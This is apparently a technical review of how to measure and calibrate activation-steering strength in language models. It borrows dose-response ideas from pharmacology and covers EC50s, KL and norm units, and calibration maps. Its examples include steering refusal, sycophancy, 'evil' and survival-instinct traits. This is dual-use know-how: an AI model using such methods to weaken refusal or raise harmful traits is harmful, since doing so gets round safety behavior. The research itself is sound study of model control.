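Comparing the effects of steering at one coefficient can't show whether potency or efficacy has changed. Pinto's earlier study relied on such a comparison, summarizing each model by the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. It interpreted a ratio above 1 as evidence that the agent context amplified steering, and below 1 as evidence that it weakened steering.

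Suppose that in chat a vector has an EC50 of 4, a Hill coefficient of 4 and a maximal effect of 100%. In one imaginary agent, its EC50 rises to 5. In another, its EC50 stays at 4 but its maximal effect falls to 58%.

| Coefficient | Effect in chat | Effect in agent with lower potency | Ratio to chat | Effect in agent with lower efficacy | Ratio to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0.42 | 3.4% | 0.58 |
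| 4 | 50% | 29% | 0.58 | 29% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 94% | 0.97 | 57% | 0.58 |

A researcher who tested only a coefficient of 4 would get a ratio of 0.58 for both agents. However, the agent with lower potency would reach an effect of 90% at a coefficient of about 8.7, while the agent with lower efficacy would not reach it at any coefficient.

Pinto recalculated the ratio at every coefficient for five of the cases, and in all five it was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. For Llama it rose from 0.067 to 1.108, and for Qwen2.5-7B, steered toward refusal, it fell from 10.05 to 0.835. Llama's ratio was 1.002 at a coefficient of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.040 at a coefficient of 53, even though their EC50s had moved in opposite directions. When two curves share a ceiling, the ratio approaches 1 near the top whichever way the EC50 has moved.

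The fitted ceilings in chat and agent agreed to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Pinto does not conclude that efficacy was the same. For a vector that reduces refusal, the fitted plateau is the lowest refusal rate reached, which doesn't show how much refusal there was to remove.

Shifting the chat curve sideways matched the agent curve better than rescaling its height in all five cases, or in four of the five when Pinto dropped the highest coefficients. The match was not exact, however. In three of the five cases, the shift at 75% of the effect differed from the shift at 25%. For Llama, the estimated shift was 1.247 at 10% of the effect and 0.779 at 90%. A drug laboratory would want evidence that the curves are parallel before reporting a single relative potency, so Gemma's 62% is best read as applying only at half effect.

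The estimated shift also depended on the formula, varying by up to a factor of three among those Pinto fitted. The four-parameter logistic fitted best in only one of the five cases. The direction of the shift was much more stable, and Pinto limits the main claim to the direction.

### A curve that turned over, and a failed prediction

Pinto excluded one case that would have shown the largest upward shift in the study. OLMo-2-7B, steered toward refusal, had an EC50 of 16.7 in chat and apparently 37.1 in the agent. The agent's response reached 0.995, almost the maximum, at a coefficient of 30, then dropped to −0.005 at 43. The software fitted a descending curve to this response, so the 37.1 was the midpoint of the drop.

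By then the model was barely producing sensible text. Only 23% of the agent's answers were coherent at a coefficient of 30, and only two of the 200 were at 43. Measuring the shift from the point where the response first crossed half effect gives −3.6 instead of +20.4. Pinto accepts neither number. The near-perfect response at 30 is also misleading, because it describes fewer than a quarter of the answers.

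Measuring curves in every new context takes a lot of work, so Pinto tried to predict the shifts from measurements that don't require the model to generate text. The predictor had ranked the earlier cases perfectly, but each ranking covered only four or five cases, which made it weak evidence. Before testing Gemma, Pinto recorded a prediction that its EC50 would be higher in the agent, with the largest normalized shift of any model. The EC50 was actually 38% lower, so for now a developer who wants to know the shift has to measure it.

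### The usable range of a steering vector

Raj measured the behavior-capability frontier, which is close to a therapeutic window. It is the largest change in behavior that a developer can get for a given loss of capability. The study steered each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy, hallucination and survival instinct, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction.

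For each behavior, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best and tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Raj measured harm with three multiple-choice tests, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC-Challenge) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag). A coefficient qualified for a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points only if the lower confidence bound on the change in each test's score stayed within that budget. Raj then checked the most effective qualifying coefficient, which could be zero, on new questions.

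| Capability budget | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Passed both checks on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With a budget of 1 point, not steering was the best permitted choice in 32 of the 56 combinations. Those 32 may still have a usable range, since Raj tested no settings between 0 and 0.5. The behavioral effects were stable, with the probability of the intended answer rising by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones.

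The small size of the tests probably explains part of the low survival rate at 1 point. Suppose steering does no net harm but changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The lower confidence bound would then be about one point below the measured change, so this harmless setting would fail a one-point budget about half the time on a single test. A developer with such a tight budget would need many more questions.

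The frontier also limits only the losses that the developer measures. Raj took the settings chosen under the 3-point budget and tested them on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, although with only 64 questions the decline was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. On Wikipedia text, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.63%. Of 288 comparisons of open-ended answers, 12 included a response that hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, a fault that a multiple-choice test cannot reveal.

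A therapeutic index based on midpoints would not detect losses of this size. In nine of ten combinations of case and context that passed Pinto's checks, the EC50 was clearly below the coefficient at which coherence had half collapsed. Their index would be above 1, even though half of the answers could already be unintelligible at the upper limit. A maximum loss of a few points is closer to what a developer would accept in a product.

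A narrow range is also harder to use safely. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that some steering methods have isolated peaks, where a small change in the coefficient makes them work much less well. When several coefficients score about the same, the researchers choose one from a stable region of the curve and keep it fixed while testing control, general capability and resistance to changes such as a reworded or translated prompt.

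### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Pharmacology's experimental methods do not depend on chemistry, so they carry over well to models. A developer can test coefficients on both sides of the midpoint, report the ceiling separately from the EC50, and measure harm at the same coefficients as benefit. This is easier with models than with patients because a developer can run the same prompt at every coefficient from an identical starting state, while a patient who has taken one dose may respond differently to the next.

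The biological explanations for dose-response curves do not apply to model controls. A drug's effect can level off because a tissue has a limited number of receptors, but a steering vector doesn't bind to anything. A refusal rate levels off because it cannot exceed 100%. A Hill coefficient of 4 for a steering vector would therefore describe a steep curve but would not be evidence of binding sites.

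Steering has no counterpart to clearance either. The body removes a drug, so its concentration falls between doses, but the developer's code can add the vector at full strength to every new token. When steering fades over a conversation, as Liscio and colleagues observed, something other than clearance must be the cause, perhaps the growing text the model has to take into account.

A developer should not treat the flat top of a steering curve as a margin of safety, because a larger steering coefficient can destroy the target behavior itself, as it did in OLMo. Once a drug has reached its maximal effect, by contrast, a somewhat larger dose often adds little benefit, and the main concern is side effects. However, JoVE notes that some drugs and toxicants also have curves that change direction.

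Finally, a steering coefficient can be negative, unlike a drug dose. The Hill equation cannot handle negative doses, because they have no logarithm. A logistic curve in the coefficient itself can include them, but it assumes the response is symmetric around its midpoint, and the two directions may have different limits. In Raj's open-ended tests, steering against sycophancy lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, while steering toward it raised the score only to 2.77. A developer who plans to use both directions needs a separate ceiling, EC50 and usable range for each.

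## In what unit should the strength of an intervention be stated?

Pinto's EC50s, the coefficients that produce half of the maximal effect on refusal, ranged from about 5 for Llama-3.1-8B to more than 2,300 for Gemma-3-12B. Coefficients can differ this much because the two models' activations differ in size. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the residual stream has a norm (length) of about 40,000 at a middle layer of this Gemma model and about 10 in the Llama model.

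Researchers have tried several units that are easier to compare across experiments than the coefficient. They range from units close to the coefficient, which describe what the developer did to the model, to units close to behavior, which describe the result and take more work to measure. Two interventions that are equal in one unit are usually unequal in the others, so anyone claiming that they had "the same effect" has to name the unit.

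| Unit | What two interventions share when their values are equal | What a developer has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | A number in the code | Nothing |
| Vector norm as a fraction of the stream's norm | The length of the push relative to the stream | Stream norms on sample text |
| Angle and norm | The alignment and length of the activation after the push | The activation at every token |
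| KL divergence on neutral text | The average disturbance to predictions on that text | Predictions with and without the push, at several coefficients |
| Shift in log-odds | The change in the odds of one answer against another | The logits of both answers, or many sampled answers |
| Mean judge score | The average rating under one rubric | Generated answers and a judge's rating of each |
| Rate in a stated population | The share of cases that show the behavior | Generated answers to a sample from that population |

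### The length of the push

When Wu and colleagues added unnormalized vectors to models in the Qwen3 family, one unit of the raw coefficient equaled between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's norm, and the variation did not follow model size. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that norms also grew exponentially from layer to layer in every model tested, at different rates even within one model family.

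The usual correction is to divide the length of the push by the length of the stream:

relative strength = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars stand for the norm. A coefficient of 1.5 on a vector of norm 40, in a stream of norm 300, has a relative strength of 0.2. Raj divides by the stream's average norm on sample text, so the actual relative strength varies a little from token to token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* rescales the added vector at every token, which makes the relative strength exact.

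Pushes of equal relative strength can still disturb models by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker pushed three models by 10% of the stream's norm and measured how much their predictions changed on unrelated sentences. The average KL divergence was between 0.0013 and 0.0024 nats in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and about 100 times larger in Gemma-3-12B. They had to cut Gemma's push to 1% to bring the three models into the same range.

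The same coefficient can also have different effects at different layers of one model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the push from a given coefficient scales with the stream's norm, which rises from about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model to about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore made the push about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the output became incoherent. But near the end of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed coefficients larger than any in the study.

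Wu and colleagues also found that normalizing was not enough. They steered five Qwen3 models two thirds of the way through their layers, using a vector with the same norm as the residual stream. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. When they used more concepts and chose the layer and strength for each model on held-out data, the shares were between 0.71 and 1.00.

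*FearCaut-Qwen* scales the push by the norm of the steering vector instead of the stream's norm. One unit is then the size of the average difference between emotional and neutral inputs, which is about a seventh of the stream's norm. "A strength of 1" could refer to either norm, so papers need to state the reference next to a relative strength.

### Angle and norm stated separately

Adding a vector to an activation both turns it and changes its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, propose stating the two changes separately:

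new activation = β · ‖h‖ · (γ · s + √(1 − γ²) · u)

Here s and u are unit vectors: s is the steering direction, and u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to s. The number γ is the cosine of the angle between the new activation and s, so 1 means full alignment and 0 means a right angle, and β is the factor by which the norm changes.

The same relative strength produces different norms and different angles to the steering direction, depending on the angle at which a token's activation starts. Suppose the push is as long as the activation. An activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction ends with a cosine of 0.71 and a norm 41% larger. One that starts with a cosine of −0.2 ends with a cosine of 0.63 and a norm 26% larger. Stating the angle and norm also lets readers compare addition with methods that rotate the activation.

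Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers recognized concepts such as toxicity about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the full activation. From the norm alone, they did hardly better than chance. The norm still affected fluency. At a cosine of 0.7, the largest norm factor tested, 1.2, always gave the lowest perplexity. Modest increases in the norm cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. If a report gave only the angle, readers could not distinguish a setting that produces fluent text from one that produces much less fluent text.

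The developer's code has to compute a new coefficient for every token to reach a chosen angle. The angle also describes the change at only one layer, so it doesn't show how later layers process that change.

### KL divergence as a common budget

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) matches vectors by how much they disturb the model on text unrelated to the target behavior. For each vector, it searches for a coefficient that gives a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 nats between the original and steered predictions, measured over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. The search never uses the behavior scores, so it cannot tune the coefficient to the result.

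Their reason for preferring KL to the norm is an approximation for small pushes:

KL ≈ ½ · α² · vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv. A vector whose value is four times another's reaches the same KL at half the coefficient.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that two activations should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. After the words "He is my", steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". Ordinary vector addition takes the shortest straight-line path to the target, but it can make "friend" more likely on the way. Park and colleagues prove that reaching the target with the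 least KL divergence best preserves the unrelated choices, if the probabilities separate cleanly into the concept and everything else. The proof covers activations that feed directly into softmax, but developers usually steer in earlier layers.

KL grows with the square of the coefficient, so doubling a KL budget raises the coefficient by only about 41%. Luo and colleagues call matched KL "an operating point rather than a dose" and warn against extrapolating from it. Budgets also differ between studies. Sadeghi and Becker compare steering directions at equal KL on 200 Wikipedia sentences, using budgets of 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats at the next token. That is roughly a fiftieth of the SteerCheck budget, though the comparison is inexact because the two budgets cover different numbers of tokens. A claim that interventions are matched by KL is hard to interpret without the budget, the text and the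 number of tokens.

Vectors with equal KL can have very different effects on the target behavior, so matching KL helps test whether a vector is specific. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B with a vector against sycophancy and measured the difference between the logits of two answers. The vector raised this difference by 4.23. At the same KL, 320 random vectors raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original vector reached 73% of its effect. The reversed vector lowered the difference by 3.90. These figures come from one behavior at one layer of one model. Raj's KL-matched random vectors hardly changed the target behavior, so the share of an effect that any disturbance would produce seems to vary.

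Neutral text is also only a stand-in for the task. Sadeghi and Becker caution that equal KL on neutral text "need not imply equal disruption of task-specific behavior", and one of their experiments shows how the two can differ. They rotated activations toward a direction, with a gate that set the size of each rotation according to the activation's current alignment with that direction. For some directions in Llama and Qwen, the gate opened two to ten times wider on the task than on the neutral sentences, so those directions got a larger push on the task for the same KL on neutral text. In the extreme case, a control that acts only on harmful requests would have almost no KL on neutral text at any strength.

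### When matching by norm and by KL disagree

The choice between norm and KL can change which interventions look equivalent, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. Different algorithms can give a sparse autoencoder's features different weights for the same activation, and the paper tests whether interventions built from those weights have the same effect.

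They used pairs of sentences that call for different next words, "is" and "are". They took the difference between the two sentences in a fixed group of features and added it to one sentence's activations, to push the model toward the other sentence's answer. They measured the effect as the change in the difference between the two answers' logits, and counted a transfer when the other sentence's answer became more likely than the original.

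The reference intervention used the autoencoder's own weights, and the alternative used weights refitted to reconstruct the activation as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues scaled the alternative by one coefficient per sentence so that it matched the reference in either total norm or KL. Unlike Luo and colleagues, they measured KL on the test sentence itself.

On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between the alternative's effect and the reference's was 0.181 logits after norm matching and 0.021 after KL matching. Both gaps are small compared with the effects, which had medians of 3.3 to 4.6 logits in the researchers' earlier tests. But a small gap can change the answer when the model is close to switching between answers. The reference produced 175 transfers. Under norm matching, the alternative missed 11 of these and produced one that the reference did not, while under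 KL matching it agreed with the reference on every input.

KL had a built-in advantage in this test because the predictions it compares include "is" and "are", the words that define the effect. When Zhang and colleagues left those two words out of the calculation, the gap rose only to 0.029 logits and two transfers were lost, so most of the advantage remained. On 40 inputs that called for "himself" or "herself", however, matching without the answer words gave a gap of 0.139 logits, worse than the 0.089 without any scaling.

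On 24 of these gender inputs, a third method, matching the norm separately at each token position, came closest to the reference. It left a gap of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for matching KL with the answer words included and 0.085 for matching total norm. The original and refitted interventions pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.998, but spread their length differently over the tokens, a difference that matching each position corrects. The set was too small for a confidence interval, and KL matching still did better on the new Llama inputs.

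Matching norms position by position can also fail badly. Zhang and colleagues constructed interventions that had the same norm as the reference at every position but a different direction. On 478 inputs to Gemma-2-9B, these differed from the reference by 0.752 logits on average and gave different results on 77 transfers. KL matching reduced the gap to 0.028 logits and the number of differing transfers to 8. For another 26 inputs, the search found no coefficient that produced a KL match.

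Even interventions with the same KL on the test sentence can have different effects if they act on different features. The researchers weakened the intervention on the agreement features until its KL matched that of an intervention on a random group of features, at about 0.001 nats. On the 25 inputs where they achieved this match, the agreement features moved the answer by 0.730 logits, compared with 0.098 for the random group.

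The search requires up to 21 coefficients for each input and uses the outputs that the researcher is trying to evaluate. Researchers can therefore use it to diagnose disagreement between interventions, but not to choose a setting in advance. A single coefficient shared by all inputs left much larger gaps.

### The same push on two prompts

A shift in log-odds is the first of these units to measure the target behavior itself. Suppose a model shows the behavior with log-odds of −4 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and an intervention adds 2 to both.

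| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before | −4 | −1 |
| Probability before | 1.8% | 26.9% |
| Log-odds after | −2 | 1 |
| Probability after | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Shift in log-odds | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in percentage points | 10.1 | 46.2 |
| Probability after divided by probability before | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| KL divergence from the original model, in nats | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Push needed to reach 50% | 4 | 1 |

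The effects are equal in log-odds. In percentage points, the effect on prompt B is more than four times as large, but as a ratio, the effect on prompt A is larger. All three comparisons are correct, so "the same effect" has no definite meaning without a stated scale. Log-odds suit a researcher testing whether an intervention works the same way on every prompt. A developer who expects a million users to send each prompt should care about percentage points, because they give the number of additional cases. Someone who wants both prompts to reach 50% needs a push of 4 in log-odds for prompt A and 1 for prompt B.

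Log-odds also put different kinds of controls on one scale, which let Bigelow and colleagues say how many examples in the prompt a given amount of steering replaces. They are easy to measure when the behavior is a choice between two possible answers. Otherwise, a developer has to estimate them from sampled text, and rare behaviors require many samples. With 1,000 answers to each prompt before the intervention, the standard error would be about 0.24 for prompt A and 0.07 for prompt B. If the behavior never appears in the sample, the estimate is minus infinity.

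A shift in log-odds can also leave the model's answers unchanged. On 1,024 new items from a fact-checking dataset, Luo and colleagues' vector raised Qwen3-14B's preference for the correct answer by 0.37 logits, but the number of correct answers did not rise detectably. DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed neither the logit test nor the accuracy test, yet it gained more from steering in conversation. The researchers had users assert something false about 64 facts, let the models reply freely, and had three people rate the replies. Steering raised the share of replies with the correct fact by 17.2 percentage points in DeepSeek and by 1.6 in Qwen, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

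### Judge scores and rates

Judge scores can be used for free text and for any kind of control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the same combined score for prompting and steering. Prompting scored about 3.0 whether the requested behavior was broad or detailed. Steering could match it for broad behaviors but fell well behind for detailed ones. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any of its components is low, so a low score doesn't show which component failed.

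A score also needs a zero point. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports its results relative to a prompt that asks for the same behavior. Steering raised hallucination scores more than 60 points above that baseline, but scores for roles such as Marie Curie or a doctor were 40 to 60 points below it. Steering did less than the prompt for these roles, but a reader who took the unsteered model as zero would wrongly conclude from the negative numbers that steering had suppressed them.

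Rubric points are convenient because a developer can ask for them, as Jin and colleagues do with trait scores. But a rise from 10 to 20 may not be the same increase in flattery as a rise from 70 to 80, and the judge model may be wrong. Luo and colleagues required their judge model to reach an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of at least 0.80 against the human raters. It reached 0.562, so they based their main conclusions on the human ratings.

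The rate of a behavior is the easiest unit to interpret if the report states the population. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward answering "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions, which they sorted by comparing each model's main answer with five sampled ones. In Llama, with the vector and KL budget held fixed, abstention rose by 44 percentage points on questions where the model gave varying wrong answers. It rose by 5 points where the model kept repeating one wrong answer, and by 7 points where its main answer was correct.

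The first two groups contained 180 and 259 questions, so pooling them would give a rise of about 21 points, which matches neither group. The same intervention would look stronger on a test set with more uncertain questions. Random vectors with the same KL also affected the uncertain questions most, raising abstention on them by 7 points. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that any push changes uncertain answers more easily, much as prompt B needs a smaller push than prompt A to reach 50%.

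Measuring a rate precisely takes many answers. A developer needs about 1,100 independent answers with the intervention and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. If the population contains groups that respond as differently as Llama's two kinds of error, each group needs its own samples of that size.

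## Can a requested amount of behavior be turned into a setting?

A developer can turn a requested amount of behavior, such as a mean flattery score of 60, into a setting by measuring a dose-response curve and finding the setting at which the curve reaches that amount. A fitted curve used this way is called a calibration map. When Jin and colleagues tested such maps on new questions, the mean score differed from the requested score by about 5 or 6 points out of 100 on average. However, a third of their requests fell outside the range that the control could produce, and a single response could score far from the requested mean.

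### From a curve to a setting

The procedure that Jin and colleagues used would work for any control with a numerical setting:

1. Choose a behavior scale, such as a judge's score from 0 to 100, and divide a set of questions into calibration questions and test questions.
2. Run the model on the calibration questions at a range of settings and record the mean score at each.
3. Fit a curve to those means that never falls as the setting rises.
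4. For each requested score, find the smallest setting at which the fitted curve reaches it.
5. Mark requests outside the fitted range as unreachable before running any tests.
6. Keep the chosen settings fixed, run the model on the test questions, and compare the mean scores with the requests.

The third step uses isotonic regression, which finds the values that never decrease as the setting increases and have the smallest total squared distance from the measured ones (Oron and Flournoy, 2017, *Centered Isotonic Regression*). It makes no other assumption about the curve's shape. The usual way to compute it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which starts at the lowest setting, looks for a value lower than the one before it, and replaces both with their average. If that average is still out of order with a neighboring value, the algorithm averages that value in too. It continues until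 no value is lower than the one before it.

The following numbers are made up. The measured score falls between settings 1 and 1.5, and it stays level between 2 and 2.5.

| Setting | Measured mean score | Fitted mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 44 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 72 | 72 |

A request for 20 lies one sixth of the way from 16 to 40, so the developer goes one sixth of the way from setting 0.5 to setting 1, which gives 0.58. For a request of 40, every setting from 1 to 1.5 fits equally well, and the rule gives 1. A request for 60 gives 2, because a larger setting would push the model harder without producing more of the behavior. The curve never reaches 80, so that request can't be met. Neither can a request for 5, unless the control also works below zero.

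Oron and Flournoy argue that flat stretches like the one at 40 are usually artifacts, since most real dose-response curves keep rising. Their centered version of the method replaces the two points at 40 with a single point halfway between them, so a request for 40 gives a setting of 1.25 instead of 1. In their simulations of small studies with yes-or-no outcomes, centering substantially reduced the error when the measurements contained reversals.

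Both versions treat every fall as noise, which is a mistake if the behavior really does decline at higher settings, as it does on some steering curves. Suppose the measured means are 20, 60, 90 and 10. Isotonic regression turns them into 20, 53, 53 and 53, so the developer would mark a request for 80 as unreachable even though the third setting produced 90. It is safer to look at the raw measurements first and fit only the rising part of the curve.

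### The PersonaDose experiment

Jin and colleagues applied the procedure to PersonaDose, a small network that they attached to a language model. The network reads the residual stream and a written description of a trait, and works out which way to push the stream. It pushes three times, recalculating the direction before each push:

h ← h + (T / 3) · v(h, t, c)

Here v is the network's output, c is the trait description, and t is how far along the process is. The setting is the flow time T, and a T of 0 leaves the model unchanged. Each language model has its own trained network, which handles all seven traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, humorous and apathetic.

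During training, T varied at random between 0.5 and 2, but the example response that the network learned from did not change with T. A judge had scored each example at 50 or more for the trait. Training did not link a particular T to a particular score, so the calibration had to supply that link.

Each trait had ten calibration questions and ten test questions. The researchers measured curves at 13 settings from 0 to 3 and requested mean scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, for a total of 28 requests per model. For each reachable request, they generated ten responses to every test question. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses separately for the trait and for coherence.

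| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable requests | 22 of 28 | 20 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Mean error in points (95% interval) | 6.1 (5.4 to 8.5) | 6.2 (5.5 to 11.1) | 4.7 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Largest error in points | 18.3 | 18.7 | 14.3 |
| Reachable requests with mean coherence of at least 75 | 19 | 20 | 13 |

Of the 56 reachable requests, 30 came within 5 points of the target and 12 missed by more than 10. The order was always right, in that a higher request for the same trait and model always produced a higher mean score. Sycophancy in Qwen was one of the more accurate cases, with mean coherence between 88.9 and 92.9:

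| Requested mean | Setting (T) | Mean on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 |
| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 |

Going from 40 to 60 took about half as large a change in T as going from 20 to 40 or from 60 to 80, as expected from an S-shaped curve. Other traits needed quite different settings in the same model. A request for 60 gave a T of 0.93 for hallucinating, 2.14 for evil and 2.97 for humorous. Settings also differed between models. A request for a sycophancy score of 40 gave a T of 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma, and the resulting mean scores were 27.6, 37.1 and 33.0. Requesting the same score therefore made the models more alike than using the same setting would have, though their scores still differed.

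### Where the errors come from

With only ten questions in each set, even a perfect fit could produce errors of about this size. If the average scores of individual questions had a standard deviation of 15 points, two random sets of ten would differ by about 5 points on average. The largest miss on Llama looks like a difference of this kind. A request for a hallucination score of 20 gave a T of only 0.12, yet the mean on the test questions was 38.3. With so slight a push, the model would probably have made up more facts on the test questions even without it. Using more questions would reduce this error, but collecting more responses to the same questions would not.

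Drawing straight lines between measured settings may add to the error. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, a straight line between two points lies above the curve, so the map predicts more behavior than the setting produces. On Llama, four of the six reachable requests for 20 produced means between 9 and 11. Measuring more settings where the curve starts to rise would test whether the straight lines caused this shortfall.

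The mean error also leaves out targets that a method could not reach. Gemma had the lowest error but could reach only half of its targets. Some targets were too high, such as 80 for evil, which none of the three models reached. Others were too low. Optimism had only one reachable target in each model, mostly because the unsteered models were already optimistic and the researchers didn't test negative settings. A developer comparing two methods should look at the number of reachable targets as well as the error, or compare errors only on targets that both methods can reach.

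Coherence has to be checked separately, because the map uses only the trait score. On Llama, the setting for a humor score of 80 produced a mean of 79.3, but mean coherence was 68.4, below the floor of 75. Checking coherence on the calibration questions isn't always enough. In a separate test on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the researchers chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept coherence at 75 or more on the calibration questions. On the test questions, coherence met the floor for only one of the three traits in Llama, two in Qwen, and all three in Gemma. A setting chosen this way has little margin, so a developer could calibrate to a higher floor than the one they need to meet.

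### Calibrating an ordinary steering vector

The calibration procedure can be used without PersonaDose. Jin and colleagues also applied it to ordinary steering vectors in Qwen and compared the results with those of a further-trained version of PersonaDose on 12 requests covering evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The ordinary vectors could reach 9 of the requests with a mean error of 8.2 points, and PersonaDose could reach 11 with a mean error of 6.2. Each mean covers only the requests that method could reach. Three other judge models scored both methods on the same 17 requests in Llama. Accuracy did not differ clearly under any of the judges, but all three rated PersonaDose's responses 12 to 16 points more coherent.

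PersonaDose's main advantage therefore seems to be a wider usable range, not a more accurate mapping from requested amounts to settings. With coherence of at least 75, ordinary vectors raised Qwen's evil score to only 3.3, while PersonaDose raised it to 71.5. No calibration could have made the ordinary vector reach a score of 40 at that level of coherence. For sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen, though, the ordinary vectors reached slightly higher scores than PersonaDose.

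### Why an update needs a new map

A calibration map describes one version of a control in one version of a model. Jin and colleagues trained their Qwen controller for another 300 steps without changing Qwen, then measured the curves again. The setting needed to reach a score of 60 fell by a third or more for each of the three traits they checked.

| Trait | T for a score of 60, before | T for a score of 60, after | Nearest test of the updated controller to the old T |
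|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2.14 | 1.22 | 90.6 at T = 2.06 |
| Sycophantic | 1.49 | 0.87 | 80.6 at T = 1.18 |
| Hallucinating | 0.93 | 0.61 | 64.5 at T = 0.90 |

The researchers did not test the old settings on the updated controller, but the last column gives an idea of the likely results. A developer who kept the old map and requested 60 would probably have got about 90 for evil, more than 80 for sycophancy and close to 65 for hallucination. Since the old map could fail badly for one trait and hardly at all for another, testing a single trait after an update would not be enough.

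Measuring the new curves for the three traits took 1,170 responses, with three responses to each of ten questions per trait at each of 13 settings. A new language model, sampling temperature or judge could also shift the curves, so a developer should record all three with the map.

### Rescaling each vector's range

A simpler approach is to give every steering vector a scale from −1 to 1. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) look for the range of coefficients over which each vector works best, then stretch or shrink it to fit that scale. They measure behavior on two-choice questions, mainly in Llama 2 7B Chat, by the average difference between the two answers' logits. For each possible range from A to B that includes zero, they compute

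loss = ½ · (|lowest − f(A)| + |highest − f(B)|) + γ · (1 − (f(B) − f(A)) / (B − A))

Here f is the average score at a given coefficient, and "lowest" and "highest" are the minimum and maximum scores on the measured curve. The first part favors a range that ends at those extremes, and the second favors a steep rise, which removes flat stretches at the ends. The constant γ balances the two, and the researchers set it to 0.1 after finding that values up to about 0.3 gave nearly the same ranges. For example, the vector for power-seeking worked best between −0.6 and 0.5, so the researchers rescaled these coefficients to −1 and 1.

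Rescaling lines up only the ends of the curves. A setting of 1 means the most that a particular vector can do, which differs between behaviors. In tests with a second vector also active, the score for corrigibility (accepting correction) varied by 5.3 logits between settings of −1 and 1, while the score for myopia (preferring immediate rewards) varied by 2.0. A setting of 0.5 isn't comparable across behaviors either, because the curves may bend differently between their ends. A setting of 0 can also steer the model when it should leave it unsteered. In the paper's example of a range from −0.8 to 1.3, a straight-line conversion would turn 0 into a coefficient of 0.25.

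A setting of 1 may not improve the behavior on a new model and dataset. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the truthful answer on 63% of questions. An unscaled coefficient of 1 lowered this to 43.5%, and a rescaled setting of 1 brought it back to only 54%. On tests of toxicity and social bias, rescaling also recovered most of the loss from the unscaled vector but did not beat the unsteered model.

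The researchers got better results, including 84% on the truthfulness test, by moving each activation to a chosen position along the vector instead of pushing every activation equally far. *RAPTOR* (2026) applies a related rule, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that estimates from an activation whether a concept is present. The rule adds the smallest push that raises the probe's probability to a target:

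α = max(0, (g₀ − g(h)) / ‖w‖)

Here g₀ is the target probability in log-odds, g(h) is the probe's current log-odds, and ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. Both methods adapt the push to each input and hit their targets exactly, but the targets are positions inside the model. If the probe's probability is 90%, the share of responses that show the behavior could be much higher or lower, so a developer would have to measure that share separately.

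### Searching for a setting

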